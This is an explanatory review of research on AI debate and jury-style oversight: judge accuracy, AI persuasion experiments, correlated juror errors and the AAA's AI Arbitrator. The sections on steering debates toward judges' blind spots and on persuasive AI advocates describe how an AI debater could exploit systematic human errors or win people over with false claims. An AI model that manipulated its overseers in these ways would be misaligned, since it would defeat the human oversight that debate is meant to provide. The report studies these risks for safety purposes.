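Parrish and colleagues reported the first results in 2022. They gave people one or two rounds of argument about hard reading-comprehension questions, and the arguments didn't make their answers more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection and found that debate did help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives the 2023 team's explanations for the difference. The 2023 judges could question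 the debaters and decide when to end the debate. They also couldn't read the story at all, while the 2022 judges had a short time to look at it.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate a story that the judge couldn't see. Quanta Magazine reports that AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time when the debaters had trained to be persuasive, compared with 54% without debate. Hiding the story probably mattered a great deal. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found little or no benefit from debate in tasks where the judge could see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the gains with hidden texts came from finding evidence, not from checking arguments better.

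A gain that comes from finding evidence is useful, but it doesn't show that debate would help a councillor spot a bad argument about a page she already has.

### Judges who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, written at the same time as the other side's, so neither had the last word. The five experiments with people produced 507 decisions, all by non-experts who each judged only one case.

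The researchers also asked participants what they believed about the general topic, and balanced the groups so that about half began with a correct belief and half with a false one. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to choose the statement that American policy in the 1970s only concerned exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. This balance let the researchers count how many judges a debate corrected and how many it misled.

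Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.028), meaning a change this large would be unlikely if debate made no difference. In the consultancy group, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.25% to 48.75%, but the judges became more confident.

The sixteen-point gain comes from a small group. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Each judge chose between two statements, so guessing would give about 50%. The debate group started below that, and some judges might have improved just by guessing again. The final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, a range that includes 50%. Chance could also explain the difference between that score and the consultancy group's final 48.75%. The result favours debate, but a larger experiment could easily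 find a smaller effect.

Another experiment tested whether a debate on one question helps people answer a related one. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic airliners and then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.56% before the debate and 58.43% on the related question afterwards. The researchers report that the benefit transfers, but this result is not statistically significant (p = 1.0). They note that final accuracy was almost the same as in the main debate group, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that anything transferred.

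Among judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61.3% of all judges in the same pool. A council could send the doubtful cases to someone else, but that would mean sending most cases, because judges were that confident in only 27.6% of their judgements. Judges who were unsure before the debate seemed to gain slightly more from it, though the difference was not significant.

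In two further experiments, judges discussed the debate in groups. The statements in all five experiments tested factual knowledge more than long chains of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements, and no outside expert verified them.

### Judges with opposite beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many have strong feelings. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to assess 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. A correct general belief isn't always enough to judge such claims. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks protect people may still wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

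GPT-4o argued both sides over three rounds and could cite reference sources, and judges could question it. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after the 448 debate sessions and the 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

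According to the paper's summary, debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points, and sceptics by 4.7. These figures are debate's final lead over consultancy, not the improvement from debate. Both groups improved by about seven points after a debate. The lead is larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made their judgements worse, and the 4.7-point lead among sceptics isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). The table therefore gives no sign that debate works better for people with mainstream views.

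The study shows that a single advocate can talk judges out of a correct answer. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% were still right at the end. Across all sessions, mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, but less so after debates.

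Part of the gain may again come from evidence the judges didn't have. The debaters received sources on each claim and could quote them, much as the earlier debaters could quote a hidden story. Rahman and colleagues didn't test whether judges who read the same sources without a debate would have done as well.

### Would people do better to believe the AI system?

In both of these experiments the consultant argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time. Outside the laboratory, a councillor who consults an AI system normally gets the system's own answer. Researchers call this open consultancy, and it is much harder for other oversight methods to beat. If the system is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it is also right 75% of the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method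 had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading AI model.

A well-known 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model could alone. These were ordinary conversations, with no opposing side. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the study's transcripts on factual questions and found that people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). People who sent none did best.

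The researchers suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise believed the model. This strategy raises scores without anyone noticing the model's mistakes, and it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. The transcripts don't prove that people used it, because hard questions could also lead to longer conversations. The pattern didn't appear on questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full.

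The team then ran two experiments of its own, on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the preliminary one, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right only 69% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answers. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, in effect a very short debate. They were right 73% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement overall.

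However, *Confirmation bias* (2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, reports that people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it matters more than the overall score because the purpose of oversight is to catch the system's mistakes.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was usually but not always correct, and spent about twenty minutes per question checking it online. Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. The freelancers' final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

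The checking also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took that as a sign that it was right. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The suggestions may have failed to help because many were poor. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

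Neither experiment tested a multi-round debate, and both used models that are now old, so they provide little evidence about how well a full debate would work. But they suggest that the appeals officer who reads an AI draft before opening the florist's file will find it harder to notice that the draft is wrong.

### Why AI judges benefit only sometimes

Developers would like AI systems to judge debates. Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges and collected more than 75,000 decisions. The table compares people with six of the AI judges, none of which was instructed to hold a particular belief.

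| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, a decline |

The AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, so debate had little to add. The paper's title is easy to misread because, although people gained more from debate, the AI judges still ended up more accurate. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, a small model that did no better than guessing after the debates.

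To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, because debate moved it towards whichever belief it had been given. With false beliefs, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. It may have been following instructions more than resisting the arguments, since the researchers told the judge both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

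Instructions can also make an AI judge more accurate. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates when it judged without a persona, and after up to 78.5% when it was told to imitate particular people, including their beliefs. Because accuracy varied this much with the instructions, these results are weak evidence for general claims about AI judges.

Elasky and colleagues give a more specific account of when debate helps an AI judge. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. One AI system proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic then said whether it agreed. Neither system had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong. They compared debate with the stronger baseline, open consultancy, in which the same proposer argued without a critic.

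The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In the table, the same model is both proposer and critic. The last two columns give, among the correct verdicts reviewed, the share in which the judge checked the answer itself instead of summarising what it had read.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
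|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. The critic was the stronger model in all five pairings, so having a stronger critic was not enough for debate to help.

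Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. They did so 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under open consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often under both. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit, so the gain there came from having an independent check and not just from more text. The size of the gain depends partly on how the judge's instructions are worded. With simpler instructions, the first pairing's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3.

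Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judges reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. This fits poorly with the 2018 theory, in which the power of debate comes from following objections through many rounds. The rebuttals probably added little because these judges could test an objection themselves, for instance by working through the input on which the critic said a program would fail. A judge who can't do that may still need the longer exchange.

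Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present their rule as a hypothesis. They also tested only AI judges, on problems with definite answers. But the two conditions are easy to test before anyone relies on a critic. The Mill Street council could give its councillors an AI system's forecasts for street closures whose effects are already known, and see whether an AI critic finds errors that the councillors miss. It could then plant a few false objections and count how many councillors check them.

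## Can a jury withstand a persuasive AI advocate?

A council would probably have a panel rather than one member judge an AI debate, hoping that some members notice what others miss. This works when the members make different mistakes. If they share a mistake, adding members only makes the wrong verdict more certain, and an AI advocate that finds the mistake can exploit it repeatedly.

### How persuasive are AI advocates?

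IBM's Project Debater could not match the rhetorical performance of the professional debaters it argued against, according to a 2021 report. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and describes four experiments in which newer systems did much better. Across the four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations.

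In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 15 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group.

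The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI systems' lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
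| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI system would have written in their place. Their deficit against the AI systems in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but their own improvement of one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

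The AI systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited the systems' replies to human length and speed. The systems normally replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the systems also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of factual claims closely predicted persuasive effect.

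In the fourth experiment, people had a conversation about Save the Children and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but it is well established that the AI system had the larger effect.

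Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would do little to protect a jury's verdict, which is usually given the same day.

### Persuasive and accurate are different things

The policy proposals had no correct answers, so these experiments can't show whether people ended up nearer the truth. But people were poor at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the persuaders' claims through an automated fact-checker and found that the share of false claims was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people felt they had learned as much from the false ones.

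Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. So a persuasive AI advocate can be truthful, but the audience's reaction gives little indication of whether it is.

Nobody argued against the AI system in these conversations, so it was like the lone consultant in the debate experiments, except that it could write far more. In a debate both sides can produce claims at the same speed, so neither gains an advantage by producing more of them, and the result depends more on whether the judge can tell good claims from bad ones. Short turns may also help the judge, but they leave a debater less room to explain a complicated error. A council could easily adopt the 100-word limit that Carro and colleagues used.

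### What seven jurors can do that one can't

Suppose seven councillors each choose between two answers and the majority decides. If each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(7, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(7 − k), for k = 4, 5, 6 and 7

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of seven. With p = 0.65 the four terms are 0.268, 0.298, 0.185 and 0.049, which add up to 0.80. Seven jurors who are each right 65% of the time therefore reach the right verdict 80% of the time.

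By the same formula, a jury's majority vote is less accurate than a single juror when jurors are wrong more often than right. If a persuasive advocate lowers each juror's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only 39% of the time. The jury loses 41 points of accuracy, compared with 20 for a single judge.

Errors are rarely independent, though. Suppose in 30% of cases all seven councillors think alike, perhaps because they read the same newspaper article. In those cases the jury is no better than one person, so its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 65% = 75.5%.

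That assumption is still fairly optimistic, because the shared judgment is right as often as any other. A shared blind spot is worse. Suppose each councillor is right on 80% of ordinary cases but only 30% of cases that depend on traffic modelling, which make up three in ten. Each councillor's average is still 65%. The jury gets 97% of the ordinary cases right and 13% of the traffic cases, or 71% overall.

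| Assumption about the jurors | One juror | Majority of 7 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 65% | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| All think alike in 30% of cases | 65% | 75.5% | 81.6% |
| Shared blind spot in 30% of cases | 65% | 71.4% | 71.2% |
| Independent, but each misled more often than not | 45% | 39.2% | 34.7% |

When jurors share a blind spot, doubling the jury doesn't make it more accurate. A jury of a thousand would be right in 70% of cases, because it would get nearly every ordinary case right and nearly every traffic case wrong.

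### Steering towards the blind spot

So far the blind spot has come up by chance. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI debaters could bring it up on purpose by steering the argument towards any questions on which the judge makes systematic errors. A judge's errors are systematic if the same kind of question always leads to the same kind of error.

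In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could expose Alice's false count because the judge tested the last remaining number correctly. But suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, when it is 7 × 13. Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, one too many. Each time she splits a range, she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Bob correctly points to the false half each time, until only 91 is left. The judge declares it prime, and Alice wins. The judge will get this debate wrong every time, even if he is right about every other number below 1,000.

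The idea that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge goes back at least to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which also considers bribes and threats. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, calls systematic human error a weak point for debate, and even the proofs behind the newer protocols assume it doesn't occur. Some evidence suggests that debaters already exploit such errors without any AI training. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reviewed judges' mistakes in debates between people and found that in 29% of those mistakes, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held.

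Voudouris proposes debate by jury as a partial remedy. If one juror out of seven thinks 91 is prime, another thinks 119 is, and the rest make other mistakes, the majority is right about both numbers. But 91 looks prime to many people because it isn't in the multiplication tables they learned at school. If four of the seven jurors think it is prime, the jury fails just as the single judge did. Voudouris therefore says that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and that aggregation can amplify an error they share.

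Even when jurors' errors are independent, the majority will sometimes be wrong. Suppose seven jurors each get a different random tenth of 1,000 small questions wrong. Alice could win with a false claim on 100 questions against a single juror, but on only about three against the majority. Even one may be enough if she can steer the debate to it. Voudouris and two co-authors make a related argument in a longer paper on judge hacking. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, the crucial test is how a jury does on the worst claims an adversary can reach, which average accuracy doesn't measure. Carro and colleagues' own debaters argued fixed statements and could not go looking for the jurors' weak points.

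### What happened when people judged in groups

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury with the same debates they had shown to single judges. With weighted voting, in which more confident jurors count for more, human accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both gains are statistically significant.

Most of this gain probably comes from the debate rather than the voting. For both results, the researchers took people who had judged alone or in discussion groups, combined their verdicts afterwards, and counted how often the combined verdict was right. Individual judges in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so simple voting added about one percentage point and weighted voting about four.

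The evidence for weighting is even weaker. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 72 groups. Simple voting produced the right answer in 31 of them before the debate and 45 after it, while weighted voting did so in 33 and then 47. Both methods gained 14 groups, so weighting already had its two-group lead before the debate.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. Groups of two to four then talked with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes, after which accuracy was 62.2%. In another experiment, each person exchanged short messages with two AI systems that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but chance could easily explain the change. Ten minutes may be too short to work through a disagreement about black holes or nuclear fusion.

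### When AI jurors give way

The AI juries did worse, partly because of how the experiment was set up. The researchers again assigned each AI juror a true or a false belief, and gave one side a one-juror majority, either two to one or four to three. Half of the panels therefore began with a majority holding the false belief, and accuracy started near 50% in panels built from one model. The experiment is therefore a better test of how AI jurors influence each other than of how often an ordinary AI jury would be right.

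None of the jury procedures significantly improved the AI panels' accuracy from start to finish. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with simple voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting, but both gains were small enough to be due to chance. Requiring the jurors to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Most of the drop came from panels that started with a correct majority and then abandoned it. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three.

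The researchers also tracked jurors who found themselves in the minority after the debate, and counted how many changed their answer during discussion.

| Panel | Correct minority jurors who gave way | Incorrect minority jurors who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 jurors, same model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 jurors, same model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 jurors, different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 jurors, different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

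When all jurors were copies of one model, those who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, while in mixed panels those who were wrong gave way more often. The difference between the two kinds of panel is statistically clear only with seven jurors. In three-juror panels of one model, the correct minority jurors were slightly more confident on average than the incorrect ones, so being more confident did not keep them from giving way.

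Discussion significantly raised the accuracy of mixed seven-juror panels, from 58.3% to 64.3%. However, their accuracy was 61.3% before the debate, so the whole procedure gained them only three percentage points. The jurors in these panels differed in both model and assigned demographic background, so it is unclear which difference helped. The researchers did not test independent voting in mixed panels, which, judging by the arithmetic above, should be the most promising combination.

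### Seven copies of one opinion

Developers often use AI juries without assigning the jurors any beliefs, for instance to decide which of two chatbot answers is better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly jurors' errors correlate in such juries. They asked the same model the same question several times and treated each reply as a vote. On a deliberately tricky set of comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means all jurors are right or wrong together.

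The researchers could predict a jury's accuracy from this correlation, written ρ. Their formula gives each case its own chance q that a juror gets it right, and draws q from a beta distribution, which describes how values between 0 and 1 spread around an average:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is near 0, all cases are about equally hard, and when it is near 1, the jurors almost always all get a case right or all get it wrong. For the same-model juries, this formula's predictions were never off by more than two percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine.

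Applied to seven jurors who are each right 65% of the time, the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation between errors | Majority of 7 is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 0.3 | 69.2% |
| 0.7 | 65.5% |
| 0.95 | 65.0% |

At the correlations that Yang and colleagues measured, the other six jurors add almost nothing to accuracy. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five. How much a jury helps also depends on whether its members lean systematically towards the wrong answer. The councillors who think alike in 30% of cases also have a correlation of 0.3, but they reach 75.5% accuracy because they have no such lean.

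Mixing models helps to some extent, but Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge pairs of chatbot answers that members of the public had already voted on. When all three models picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of cases. If their disagreements with the human vote had been independent, this would have happened in only 3.5% of cases.

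That figure probably overstates the shared error, as the researchers point out. Each pair of answers had just one human vote, so whenever a voter made an odd choice, all three competent judges would disagree with it. When Han and Kim compared whole chatbots, where odd votes tend to cancel out, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23 comparisons. Adding a second judge helped when the first was bad. The OpenAI model reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 comparisons and was right on seven. Requiring another judge to agree left eight conclusions, of which seven were right. But pairing two good judges brought no improvement, and a majority vote of five judges ranked the chatbots less accurately than the best single judge.

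Disagreement among AI jurors doesn't prove that they are independent. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury judged 60 debates and was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers had no expert verdicts to show which jurors were right, so they did not rely on the jury for their main findings.

### Choosing a jury for Mill Street

A council that wants a jury for its debate about shop takings should first find out whether its jurors make the same mistakes. It could have each councillor separately judge debates about the past street closures that it uses to test an AI critic. If two councillors are each wrong in 35% of the cases, they would both be wrong in about 12% if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong in the same 25% of cases, the second adds little to the first, and the council would do better to replace one of them than to add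 an eighth juror. Nobody in these cases is trying to mislead this particular jury, so the council should also include some debates in which the losing side argued hard for a plausible falsehood.

How jurors are chosen therefore matters more than how many there are, and it helps to choose people who would make different mistakes. Seven councillors from different parties may disagree about parking and still all overlook the same absurd assumption in a traffic model. A traffic engineer in one of those seats would catch it, but the other six could outvote her. To address this, the council could let any juror pause the vote until a specific factual objection has been checked.

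The jurors should write down their verdicts before they talk. In these experiments, discussion did not make human juries more accurate, and AI panels built from a single model did worse when they had to agree. The written verdicts also let the council see how many jurors changed their minds during discussion, and in which direction. The jurors still won't be fully independent, because they have all read the same debate.

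Weighting jurors' votes by confidence is riskier than the headline result suggests, because it would give extra votes to an advocate that is good at making people feel sure. Very confident judges were right more often after a debate, but a lone AI consultant raised confidence without raising accuracy. If the council uses weights at all, it could base them on how often each juror's confidence proved justified in the test cases.

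The council can require more than a bare majority when a wrong approval would do serious harm. With seven independent jurors who are each right 65% of the time, a simple majority approves 20% of wrong answers, while a rule of six out of seven approves less than 1%. The stricter rule approves only 23% of right answers, however, so the council would have to send most of them elsewhere for checking. It also protects against wrong answers only if each juror is right more often than wrong. If the advocate exploits a shared weakness that gives each juror a 70% chance of accepting the wrong answer, six or more of the seven will accept it about a third of the time.

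## What happens when an AI system drafts a ruling?

When an AI system drafts a ruling, usually only one person checks the draft and signs it, whereas several people on a jury have a chance to notice an error. The most developed example is the AI Arbitrator, which the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitration cases, opened to users in November 2025. In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts normally enforce the decision, called an award. The AAA has published estimates of the time and money the AI Arbitrator saves, but there appear to be no public figures on how often its drafts are right or how often human arbitrators change them.

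### From claim to award

Suppose a contractor has repaved the entrance to a clinic and wants the last $18,000 of his bill, but the clinic won't pay because rainwater now runs towards its door. The AAA started with this kind of case, a two-party construction dispute over money that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The limit in May 2026 was $25,000 per claim, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

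The process starts only if both sides agree. If the clinic declines, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration. Otherwise, the contractor uploads his position statement, exhibits and supporting legal authorities. The AI system extracts his claims and describes each document, and he can correct the descriptions. The clinic files its response in the same way, and further replies may follow. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the parties exchange submissions in ten-business-day cycles, and the AI system selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. Either party may object to the choice.

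The AI system then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and both parties can comment. The arbitrator reads the summary and comments and confirms which issues the system should analyse. The system analyses them, the arbitrator gives feedback, and the system drafts an award with reasons. The arbitrator revises the draft if necessary and issues the final award.

The parties can review the summaries but never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. If the summary lists a ten-day deadline for the clinic to report defects when the contract allowed thirty days, the clinic can point out the mistake. But if the system wrongly concludes that an email doesn't count as a report, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award is final.

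On its website, the American Arbitration Association calls the system mainly a tool for analysis and summary, and stresses that it doesn't decide cases on its own. But under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision in the case". The wording of the rules seems more accurate, because a draft that sets out who owes what, and why, is a proposed decision, even though it binds nobody until the human arbitrator issues it.

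### What the AAA has tested

The AAA developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI business of the consultancy McKinsey. Mondaq reports that they trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Those awards contain the arbitrators' reasoning, so the system can learn how arbitrators get from a contract clause and invoices to a result, but it can also learn their prejudices. Omer Er, a partner at the law firm Michelman & Robinson, warns in Mondaq's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* that this training may entrench past bias and disadvantage legal arguments that never came up in the old awards.

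The American Arbitration Association tested the system against completed cases before launch. Its *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides for the United Nations body on international trade law, gives the standard as "human parity", not "theoretical perfection". The slides include no results.

Human parity is a reasonable standard, but applying it requires knowing how often human arbitrators agree with each other. Suppose two experienced arbitrators who read the same file would choose the same winner in 80 cases out of 100. An AI system that agrees with past awards 80% of the time would then be doing as well as a second arbitrator. If the arbitrators would agree in 95 cases, the same 80% would be poor. Even a system at parity might repeat past arbitrators' errors, since a completed case shows what an arbitrator decided, not whether the decision was correct.

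If an arbitrator misunderstands drainage clauses, only that arbitrator's cases suffer, but a system that misunderstands them will put the same mistake into every draft on the subject, whoever reviews it. This is the same problem of correlated errors that arises among jurors, except that here the errors are correlated across cases.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now offers the AI Arbitrator for commercial as well as construction disputes, still only for two-party cases decided on documents alone, according to its page *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*. In May, according to National Law Review, the AAA was planning to add insurance disputes between healthcare providers and payers next, and later cases with several parties or across borders. The AAA received 580,000 cases of all kinds in 2025, so using the system in even a small share of them would produce a large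 number of draft rulings. Good results on construction contracts would be only limited evidence of how well the system works in other fields.

As of July 2026, the platform accepted only claims for money, so it could not have handled the florist's appeal over her permit. *Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Dechert, reports that the AAA considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts.

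### Where the savings estimates come from

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises on its page that its AI Arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45% and resolves disputes 20 to 25% faster. These are the AAA's own estimates, and they seem to come from trials before launch. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, already gave savings of 20 to 25% in time and at least 35% in cost, and attributed them to "early testing". The system opened to users three weeks later, so those earlier figures can't come from cases users had filed.

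The website now labels the same figures "early results from the AI Arbitrator". It also shows them beside an offer that includes commercial cases, although the detailed answer further down the page mentions only construction.

The AAA's time estimates don't agree with each other either. It told Mondaq that a small documents-only case usually takes 60 to 75 days and should take 30 to 45 with the AI Arbitrator, a saving of 40 to 50%. Its other estimate, a saving of 20 to 25%, would leave the case at 45 to 60 days. Either estimate might be right, but the AAA could settle the question by publishing how long its real cases have taken.

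### How AI judges compare with human ones

Experiments have compared AI systems with real judges on the same case file. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and how sympathetic the defendant appeared. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character.

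Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI* and found the opposite pattern. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and changing its instructions did not make it behave like the human judges. In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they used a car accident case in which the judge had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the case in an earlier study did so 52% of the time.

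These results favour AI drafting for a dispute like the one over the clinic's entrance, where both parties mostly want someone to apply the contract. They don't show that an AI system would be the better judge in general. The second case had an answer the researchers could identify in advance, and judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would be unjust. The evidence on sympathy is also mixed, since the 61 judges in the car accident study showed no sign of being swayed by it.

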